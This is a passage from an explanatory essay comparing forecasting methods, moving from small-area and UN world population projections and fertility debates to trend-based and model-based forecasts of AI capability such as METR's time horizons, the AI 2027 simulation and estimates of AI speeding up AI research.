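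Some evidence still favors the full method. *Evaluation of a New Simplified Population Projection Model* (Wilson and Grossman, 2022) presents a cohort-component model that keeps births, deaths, arrivals and departures separate but estimates most of the local rates from national patterns. The model was more accurate than Hamilton-Perry in forecasts for Tasmania's 29 local government areas. Wilson and Grossman scaled both models to the same totals from linear and exponential extrapolation, because earlier research had found that such scaling usually improves forecasts by age.

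### "What if" questions and extra causes

A second argument for complex models is that planners want to use them to test scenarios. A county can't use a straight-line projection to estimate how many classrooms it would need if birth rates fell by a tenth, because the projection has no birth rate to change. The Hamilton-Perry method can't show the effect of halving migration, because its ratios combine migration with deaths. Rayer rated extrapolation poor for such scenarios, the cohort-component method average and structural models good. Smith accepted that simple models don't suit some purposes, but argued that many users want only an accurate total and that paying for detail they won't use wastes money. Rayer proposed using extrapolation for the totals and a more complex model to divide them by age.

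Planners can trust some "what if" answers more than others. The effect of a lower birth rate on the number of five-year-olds is almost a matter of arithmetic, but the effect of a new highway on a town's population has to be estimated from a past statistical relationship, which may not last.

Chi (2009), in *Can knowledge improve population forecasts at subcounty levels?*, tested such relationships in Wisconsin's cities, villages and towns. He fitted four regression models to population change since 1970, using demographic and economic conditions, transport, natural amenities and land available for development, and then forecast 2000 populations from 1990. The regressions had smaller errors on average than the extrapolations, but one of the extrapolations was often the least biased toward high or low forecasts. Chi concluded that the regressions had not outperformed the extrapolations.

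The main problem was that the coefficients changed between the period he fitted and the period he forecast, and they changed faster for smaller places. If good highway access added five percentage points to a town's growth in the 1980s but only one in the 1990s, a forecaster using the 1980s figure would be four points too high for every town near a highway, and averaging over many towns wouldn't remove the error.

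Two follow-up studies tried to fix the regression approach. *Small area population forecasting* added the growth and characteristics of neighboring places to the regression and used Wisconsin's official extrapolations as the benchmark. In *Small-Area Population Forecasting in an Urban Setting*, Chi, Zhou and Voss (2011) argued that regressions had fallen short because the same factor has different effects in cities, suburbs and the countryside.

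### Machine learning for small areas

A machine learning program can search for such differences by itself, given enough data. In *Evaluation of the best M4 competition methods for small area population forecasting*, Wilson, Grossman and Temple tested the ten best methods from M4, an international contest for forecasting time series from many fields. The method that won M4 combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a standard technique that gives recent values more weight. The tests covered about 2,070 areas in Australia, typically with 10,000 people each, and 2,050 in New Zealand, typically with 2,300.

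They compared these with two simple methods. The first used the linear rule for growing areas and the exponential rule for shrinking ones, which is close to Rayer's composite. The second averaged constant share with a version of share of growth. The table gives the median error of ten-year forecasts after the researchers scaled them to match the national forecast.

| Country | Linear/exponential rule | Share-based rule | Ten contest methods |
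|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.5% | 7.1% | 6.0% to 6.7% |
| New Zealand | 8.8% | 6.5% | 7.5% to 9.9% |

In Australia, most of the contest methods did slightly better than both rules. In New Zealand, none of them beat the share-based rule at ten years. At five years, only the contest winner beat both rules, and only from one of the two launch years. Wilson and colleagues had just 15 to 21 yearly figures for each area, which is little data for training a neural network.

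Two of the contest methods also failed in Prestons, a fast-growing area of New Zealand, a country of about 5 million people. One forecast more than 1 million residents for the area and the other forecast 43 million. The researchers replaced both forecasts with the linear rule's, reasoning that any practitioner would have caught the mistakes, so the published errors exclude these failures. They recommend building local limits into the methods.

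Machine learning has done better where it could learn from many places at once. Boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision rules, forecast the 2010 population by age group in 50,965 US census tracts more accurately than Hamilton-Perry, with fewer extreme misses. Grossman, Bandara and colleagues (2022) combined machine learning with demographic methods in *Can machine learning improve small area population forecasts?* The Office for National Statistics' *Geospatial machine learning for intercensal small area population estimates* (2026) assesses machine learning for estimating current small-area populations between censuses. Better estimates would give forecasters a better starting point.

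Large local errors are likely to remain. Wilson and Grossman report that in thirty years of Australian local projections the median error after ten years was 5.4%, but the projections for one area in twenty were off by more than 23.5%. A council deciding whether to build a school needs to know how likely an error that large is. Grossman, Bandara and colleagues (2024) found little earlier research on methods that attach a range to each small-area forecast, and tested such methods in *Development and evaluation of probabilistic forecasting methods for small area populations*.

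## The United Nations projections and falling fertility

Population forecasts are usually more accurate for large places than for small ones, and demographers have done best with the world as a whole. In 1958 the United Nations (UN) projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. In 1998 it put the figure at 6.06 billion, so the 1958 projection was 3.6% too high. The 1960 doomsday equation was 13% too high for 2000. The UN gets its world total by projecting each country with the cohort-component method and adding up the results.

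### World totals and single countries

*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report by the US National Research Council, checked the UN's record. The UN's population projections for 2000 were all too high, by between 1% (made in 1996) and 7% (made in 1968), largely because fertility in several countries had fallen faster than forecasters expected.

The UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was 6.49 billion people, which was 7% too high. The UN expected the average number of children per woman to fall from 4.7 in the late 1960s to 3.3 in the late 1990s, but by later estimates it fell from 4.9 to 2.8. The UN expected the world to add 3.2 billion people between 1965 and 2000, but it added about 2.7 billion. The projection therefore overestimated growth, the part the UN had to forecast, by nearly a fifth.

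The populations of single countries were much harder to project. *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s*, an appendix to the National Academies study, covers four sets of projections from the UN, four from the World Bank and one from the US Census Bureau. The table gives their average error across countries and the errors of two simple rules.

| Lead time | Agencies' projections | Constant growth rate | No change |
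|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 5.7% | 17.4% |
| 20 years | 12.2% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| 30 years | 17.2% | 22.6% | 41.0% |

The comparison is unfair to the agencies at short lead times. The simple rules started from the population figures the UN accepted in 1998, while the agencies had to use the figures available at the time, which were wrong by 3.3% on average. A census in 1991, for example, cut estimates of Nigeria's population by almost 30%. After adjusting for this difference, the agencies' error at 20 years was about two-thirds that of the constant-growth rule and one-third that of the "no change" rule.

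The cohort-component method had no such advantage over simple rules for US states, where migration matters more than it does for most countries. Birth rates were also falling in much of the world, so assuming a constant growth rate worked poorly. The straight-line rule, which was more accurate than the exponential in US counties, might have done better.

Some errors were much larger than the average. One in ten of the 30-year projections was more than 30% too high, and another one in ten was more than 20% too low. Errors were two to three times as large for the about two dozen countries whose growth rate changed abruptly, often because of war. Twenty-year projections missed by 19% on average for countries with under a million people but by only 4% for those with more than 100 million, which hold about 60% of the world's population.

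### Errors that cancelled

The world total was more accurate than most of the country figures in it because overestimates for some countries partly offset underestimates for others. Thirty years ahead, the country figures missed by an average of 17%, but the average error was only 6% when overestimates were counted as positive and underestimates as negative.

Errors also offset each other within countries. Forecasters usually overestimated births, which raised their totals, and underestimated declines in mortality, which lowered them. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN projected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. For ages of about 15 to 64, its errors for major world regions were within 2%.

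Errors stop cancelling when most of them run in the same direction. This happened with the UN's projections when fertility fell unexpectedly fast in several countries at once, as it did with the COVID-19 ensembles.

### People who are already alive

Most of the accuracy comes from people forecasters can already count. The world had 673.6 million children under five in 2019, and in 2024 it had 667.8 million children aged five to nine, or 99.1% as many. The share was above 98% for every older group up to the late forties, according to the data tables in *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025). Migration cancels out worldwide, so these shares depend almost entirely on survival, which changes slowly.

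An example shows how this limits a forecast's error. Suppose a country has 100 people, of whom 75 will still be alive in 30 years, and another 65 people will be born in the meantime and survive. The population will then be 140. A forecaster who expects 15% too many births will predict about 150, an error of 7%. For the first 15 or 20 years, nearly all the mothers are already alive, so a forecaster can be wrong only about how many children each one has. After that, a mistake about births also makes the number of mothers wrong, and the error compounds.

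The National Research Council noted that about half of the people alive in the late 1990s would still be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the population. Their share in 2100 will be far smaller, because most of the people alive then will be the children and grandchildren of people who aren't born yet.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes 79% of the population increase projected up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to population momentum, which is growth caused by the youthful age structure that past growth left behind. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion by the late 2050s, which would keep births from falling much for a while even as each woman has fewer children.

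### How the UN forecasts births

UN demographers project fertility with a two-phase statistical model. In the first phase, a country's fertility is still falling from a high level, and the size of the next fall depends on the current level. Falls are small at first, largest in the middle of the decline, and small again as fertility gets low. The sum of two logistic functions describes this pattern. The demographers fit this curve to each country's past, pulling the estimates for countries with a short record of decline towards the average of the others, much as IHME's first COVID-19 model did for states with few deaths.

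The second phase covers countries that have completed the decline. Here fertility moves up and down around a long-run level, *L*:

next year's fertility = *L* + *r* × (this year's fertility − *L*) + a random change

The constant *r* is a little below 1, so fertility in a country below its long-run level *L* drifts slowly back up. Suppose *L* is 1.6, *r* is 0.97 and a country's fertility is 1.0. Without random changes, fertility would be 1.32 after 25 years and 1.47 after 50. The demographers estimate this phase from countries where fertility fell below two children per woman and then rose.

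UN demographers run the model thousands of times with different random changes and pass each path through the cohort-component steps. The median of the results is the UN's main projection, or medium variant, and the spread gives the probabilities the UN publishes.

The second half of this procedure is mechanistic, but the birth rates come from a curve fit. The fertility model has no terms for schooling, marriage, housing or contraception, and it forecasts a country's fertility only from past fertility there and elsewhere. The method therefore resembles Thompson and Whelpton's in the 1940s, except that a fitted model replaces their judgment about where birth rates would settle. It also gives probabilities, which theirs did not, but these cover only futures that resemble the fertility histories in the data.

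### The 2024 revision

In its 2024 revision, the UN projects that the world population will grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% probability that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% ten years earlier. In the medium variant, fertility falls from 2.25 births per woman in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100. Recovery in the countries with the lowest fertility slows this fall but doesn't keep the world average at replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself.

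The UN's population projection for 2100 has changed substantially in a short time. In 2013 it was 10.9 billion, about 700 million more than it is now. The UN raised it to 11.2 billion in 2015 and has lowered it in every revision since. The UN usually publishes a revision every two years, but the 2024 one was still current in the summer of 2026. *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), published in the Austrian newspaper Kurier on 10 July, gave the UN forecast as 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and news reports that August compared new research with the same figure.

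### Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak in 2056

In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect world population to peak about three decades sooner than in the UN's medium variant. If current trends continue, they expect a peak of about 9 billion people around 2056, as reported in *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. This is close to the UN's low variant, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053 and assumes about half a child less per woman than the medium variant.

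Part of their case is that world fertility is already below replacement. The familiar replacement level of 2.1 children per woman applies to rich countries. In The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here*, Fernández-Villaverde calculates a world figure of 2.21. About 1.08 boys are born for every girl, so women need 2.08 births on average to have one daughter. Only about 94% of girls live to childbearing age, and 2.08 / 0.94 is 2.21. The UN puts actual fertility in 2026 at 2.23, just above replacement, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it at no more than 2.19. They don't insist on the exact year fertility fell below replacement, since the difference is only a few hundredths of a child and the data are less precise than that.

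Some recent estimates of global fertility are lower than the UN's because they use newer birth counts. The UN estimated 705,000 births for Colombia, but the national statistical agency counted 510,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world’s birthrate may already be below replacement level*. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that births across 37 countries with recent data were about 1.65 million, or 9.3%, below the UN's projections.

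Those figures imply that the UN had projected nearly 18 million births for the 37 countries, a small part of the roughly 130 million births worldwide each year. Unregistered births could also explain some of the gap, but probably not all of a shortfall this large across so many countries. Much of the world's future population growth depends on African countries, where birth counts are least reliable. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that estimates for some of these countries are too high.

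They also base their case on a model of fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950, which splits each one's fertility into a worldwide pattern and a trend of its own. The worldwide pattern peaked in 1978. Of the country trends, 219 were negative and none was levelling off, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The steepest falls were in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. In 2025 fertility was about 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.52 in Brazil.

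Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's 2056 population peak also comes from extrapolated fertility. In a sense it is the simpler curve fit of the two, because they assume current declines will continue, while the UN adjusts its fertility paths based on the history of other countries. Both projections then apply much the same arithmetic to much the same starting population.

### IHME's forecast from education and contraception

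In 2020 IHME published a population forecast that tries to model why fertility falls. Its researchers used the number of children that women born in a given year have had by age 50, which avoids the distortion from postponed births that misled demographers in the 1930s. They predicted this number mainly from how long women had spent in school and what share of those who wanted contraception could get it. They then converted it into birth rates for each age and year.

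IHME forecast that the world's population would peak at 9.73 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion by 2100, while the UN at the time expected 10.9 billion for that year. In IHME's forecast, fertility falls between 2017 and 2100 from 2.37 to 1.66 births per woman worldwide and from 4.6 to 1.7 in sub-Saharan Africa. IHME calculated that 0.1 more births per woman would add about 500 million people by 2100, so small differences between fertility models produce large differences in projected population.

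Because the model includes causes, IHME could use it to answer "what if" questions that the UN's fertility model cannot. For example, IHME projected a population of about 6.3 billion in 2100 if countries met the UN's development targets for schooling and contraception. But the forecast needs future schooling and contraception as inputs, and IHME extended those from past trends. IHME's later COVID-19 model depended on forecasts of mobility in the same way. Some of the variation in fertility is unrelated to schooling or contraception, and IHME handled that part statistically.

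Some of IHME's 2020 fertility forecasts were soon too high. IHME expected fertility to fall to about 1.2 children per woman in Italy and Spain and 1.17 in Poland by 2100, but by 2024 Italy and Spain were already at or below 1.2 and Poland was at about 1.1. A Spanish demographer pointed out to Medical Xpress (2024) that IHME, in an update that year, expected world fertility to fall below replacement around 2030, while the UN expected this around 2050.

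Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's results also raise doubts about the mechanism. They found that none of the usual explanations, including women's education, accounts for the pattern of recent declines. If fertility is dropping fastest among the less educated, a model that relies on schooling to bring it down may miss much of the decline. The relationship between a cause and its effect can change over time, as it did in the regressions for Wisconsin's towns.

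| Forecast | Peak population | Year of peak | Where future fertility comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, medium variant, 2024 | 10.3 billion | 2084 | Model fitted to past fertility, with slow recovery from very low levels |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 | Forecasts of schooling and contraception |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion | about 2056 | Current national trends continue |
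| United Nations, low variant, 2024 | 8.95 billion | 2053 | Medium variant minus about half a child |

*Birth Dearth or Baby Boom*, by the policy researcher Pielke, shows that a fourth group, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, has raised its estimates for 2100 since 2013, while the UN has lowered its own.

### Whether low fertility recovers

If a country's fertility stays at 1.0 children per woman, each generation has roughly half as many children as the one before, and 100 births become about 11 after three generations. At 1.6, they become about 44. *Long-term population projections* (2024) finds that if the world's population ever stabilizes, its size will depend on when fertility starts to rise back towards replacement. One reason the UN's projections are higher than Fernández-Villaverde's is that the UN assumes fertility will partly recover, according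 to AEI's *the global fertility crisis is worse than you think*.

The case for a recovery rests partly on past rebounds. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2 from its low point. Much of the rise occurred because women were no longer postponing births as quickly.

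In 32 of the 40 countries, fertility has since fallen back below 1.5, and more than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006. A model of low fertility fitted to the recovery years would project a temporary timing effect as a lasting tendency. IHME's reliance on Wuhan in March 2020 had the same weakness. The paper's 15-year forecasts, made with a neural network and with a simpler spline model, put more countries below 1.5 than the UN does, but fewer below 1.3 than IHME does.

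The deeper disagreement is about whether anything pulls fertility back up. In the UN's model, the gap between a country's fertility and its long-run level shrinks by itself. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reply that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, the average can fall a long way if a few women in each group decide to have one fewer. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from the evidence on rich countries. They argue that changing norms about work, parenting and leisure have made parenthood less central to adult life, and such a change doesn't reverse when incomes or housing costs do.

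None of this proves that fertility will stay low. Demographers in 1943 also had good reasons to expect low birth rates, and the baby boom followed. On whether fertility will recover, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write, "We do not know," in the conclusion of their paper, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*. Their best guess is a small rebound as postponed births arrive, with East Asia stuck near 1 and Latin America around 1.2. They add that AI, or a growing share of people from groups that have larger families, could change this forecast.

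The record since 2006 favors a path below the UN's for the next decade or two, because the fertility recoveries in the UN's data have mostly faded and recent births have been lower than it projected. The record is much weaker evidence on whether the population will peak in 2056 or 2084, because both dates depend on births to people who are now children or not yet born.

The world total won't settle the question soon. Published projections for 2050 range from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), and the UN's projections for 2000 missed by up to 7%. Yearly births in low-fertility countries are a quicker test. South Korea's fertility has risen for two years in a row, from a low of 0.72 in 2023 to about 0.8. The rise is equally consistent with the start of the slow recovery in the UN's model and with a brief catch-up of postponed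 births. In Singapore, fertility fell from 0.97 to 0.87 in 2025, despite generous payments to parents.

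## Trend-based and model-based forecasts of AI

AI forecasters can check their forecasts sooner than demographers can, because companies keep releasing new models. The most widely used trend-based forecast comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the length of tasks that AI models could complete and extended the trend. The best-known model-based forecast is the simulation behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass human experts.

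### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each model tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In one form, the curve is

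chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

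METR makes its forecast by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against release date. The line represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They concluded that, if the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Going from a one-hour horizon to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months each. The forecast is a pure curve fit because it has no term for computing power, money or researchers.

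### Scoring the trend line

The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about one hour. The table projects that figure forward at two doubling times and compares the projections, in hours, with later measurements.

| Rule | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.7 | 32 |
| METR's measurement | about 12 (5.3 to 66) | up to 27, on new tasks |

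The seven-month trend was much too slow. The February measurement is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its 95% range was above the three hours the trend implied. By November the trend's forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. A forecast based on four-month doublings came within 20% of the November figure, but nobody in March 2025 could be sure that the faster recent growth would last, and Kwa and colleagues gave the seven-month rate as their main result.

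The November figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who also report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. They first had to change the tasks, because the old set had so few long ones that METR had declared any reading above 16 hours unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

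The change of tasks makes the November score less certain. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling every 7.7 months, about half the speed that METR found on the new tasks. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, in which case the November score would have been higher on the old tasks. Or the February estimate may have been too high. Growth from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range, to 27 would mean a doubling every 3.8 months. Either way, the seven-month forecast was too low, but the data can't show whether the four-month one was slightly too high or too low.

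METR's estimates of AI time horizons shifted when it enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and measured 14 models again (METR, 2026). The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the others.

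In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she judged this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though it was measured on the new tasks.

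### How firm the measurements are

METR fits a logistic curve in which every doubling of task length is the same step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without that assumption. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Horizons passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between those dates, so part of their growth probably reflects the scale rather than better models.

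If a model fails a few very easy tasks, perhaps for trivial reasons, its fitted curve becomes shallower, which means a smaller *b* in the formula above. The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of its 50% horizon when *b* is 1, and a sixteenth when *b* is 0.5. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

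The estimated doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in how long the tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in these human times, including from people who tried a task and failed. A plausible systematic error in the times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is twice too long, the trend line moves up by one doubling and its slope stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such a bias by hiring stronger people for harder tasks, but the published data do not allow a test of this.

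### An S-shaped curve through the same data

A curve that levels off can fit METR's horizons, as it can fit early epidemic data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted one in place of METR's exponential. The paper put the curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, at 6 June 2025, and concluded that capabilities might plateau soon. It argued that gains from larger models and more data had already levelled off, that growth continued for a while because companies trained models to reason through a problem before answering, and that gains from reasoning would level off too.

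A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models METR had measured by early June 2025 had horizons of about two hours, so a curve with its inflection point near them would level off at around four hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded four hours in the month the paper appeared, and models have since gone far beyond that. The fit also minimised errors in hours instead of in the logarithm of hours, so the few longest horizons largely determined the result.

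Growth may still have a limit despite this failure, since a curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling would fit the newer data. METR declines to fit such curves because it sees no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, as they did in epidemic forecasts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, agrees that reasoning models mattered but draws a different lesson. It compared several measures of AI capability and found that most progress sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. On this account, METR's seven-month rate was too low because it averaged a slow period and a fast one. Epoch cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work where correct answers are harder to check.

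### The AI 2027 simulation

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, simulated many possible futures to forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers. The simulation started from METR's time horizons and varied the current horizon, its doubling time and the horizon required across runs. In some runs the doubling time stayed constant, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The simulation also allowed AI to speed up research along the way.

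If the first doubling takes *D* months, the next takes 0.9*D*, then 0.81*D*, and so on. All the doublings together take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = *D* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*D*.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, much as the population in the 1960 equation became infinite on a fixed date. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that the horizon starts at one hour.

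| Doublings | Horizon | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | about 1,000 hours (half a working year) | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | about 1 million hours (500 working years) | 80 | 35 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 40 |

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of this curve. Titotal objected that the starting point barely affects the forecast. If the horizon starts at one minute instead of one hour, reaching 1,000 hours takes 16 doublings instead of 10. The extra doublings add 24 months at a constant rate, but under 7 months if each doubling is shorter than the last. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on the data. Titotal also noted that the curve fits METR's earlier horizons poorly when extended backwards, and that a chart the team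 had circulated did not show what the simulation produced.

The team defended its assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. It argued that a person who can manage a month-long project needs few new skills for a two-month one, so later doublings should be easier. It also argued that an AI that could do any task people can do would have no upper limit on its horizon. These are reasons to expect some shortening, but they don't show that the figure should be 10%. METR had compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. The team accepted that the chart was wrong, corrected the simulation and moved its forecasts somewhat later.

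The curve then did well in its first test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that METR's 80% horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their April 2025 simulation. Against the mistaken chart, the ratio was only 0.66. But this test covers less than a year. With a first doubling of four months, three doublings take 10.8 months on the shrinking schedule and 12 on the constant one, so matching the data over that period doesn't distinguish the two schedules.

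### Grades for the scenario, and a new model

The rest of the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its numerical predictions and estimated in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It had also predicted that OpenAI would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of roughly $20 billion. As more data arrived, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

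By then they had replaced the simulation with their AI Futures Model, from December 2025. It represents AI development as a loop in which researchers and computing power produce better AI, which then does part of the research. The new model is more mechanistic than the first simulation, but it still depends on METR's trend, which the team used to set how capable AI must become to automate coding. They called that milestone the Automated Coder, meaning AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

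In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's data now implied faster growth. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new date therefore reflects a change of judgment as well as new measurements.

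In August the team pointed out two serious weaknesses in its use of time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and forecasters disagree strongly about how quickly doublings will shorten. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the gain, the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

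That date depends heavily on the first number, which is in dispute. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029, and starting from 4 gives about September 2027. The forecasters also tried a method based on revenue and found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. After weighing the methods, Kokotajlo settled on a median of November 2027, Halstead on January 2029 and Lifland on January 2030.

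### AI that speeds up AI research

A trend line includes whatever has sped up progress so far, but it cannot represent AI progress that speeds up further progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's search for this feedback at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. On a combined index of many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

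Other choices in the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

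Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Better AI comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on trend, discovery speeds up with the square root of the work done. Researchers must therefore get four to nine times as much done.
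3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate. But the square root in the second step is an assumption. If experiments mattered more than researchers' work, the required speed-up would be larger, and the reported 12 times would not explain a doubling.

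The feedback between AI progress and AI research accelerates if each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement requires, and fades if it adds less. An epidemic has a similar threshold at one new infection per case. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to estimate which side of its threshold AI research is on. Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the speed-up compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

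The AI Futures Model included this feedback but still underestimated it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised. He notes that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

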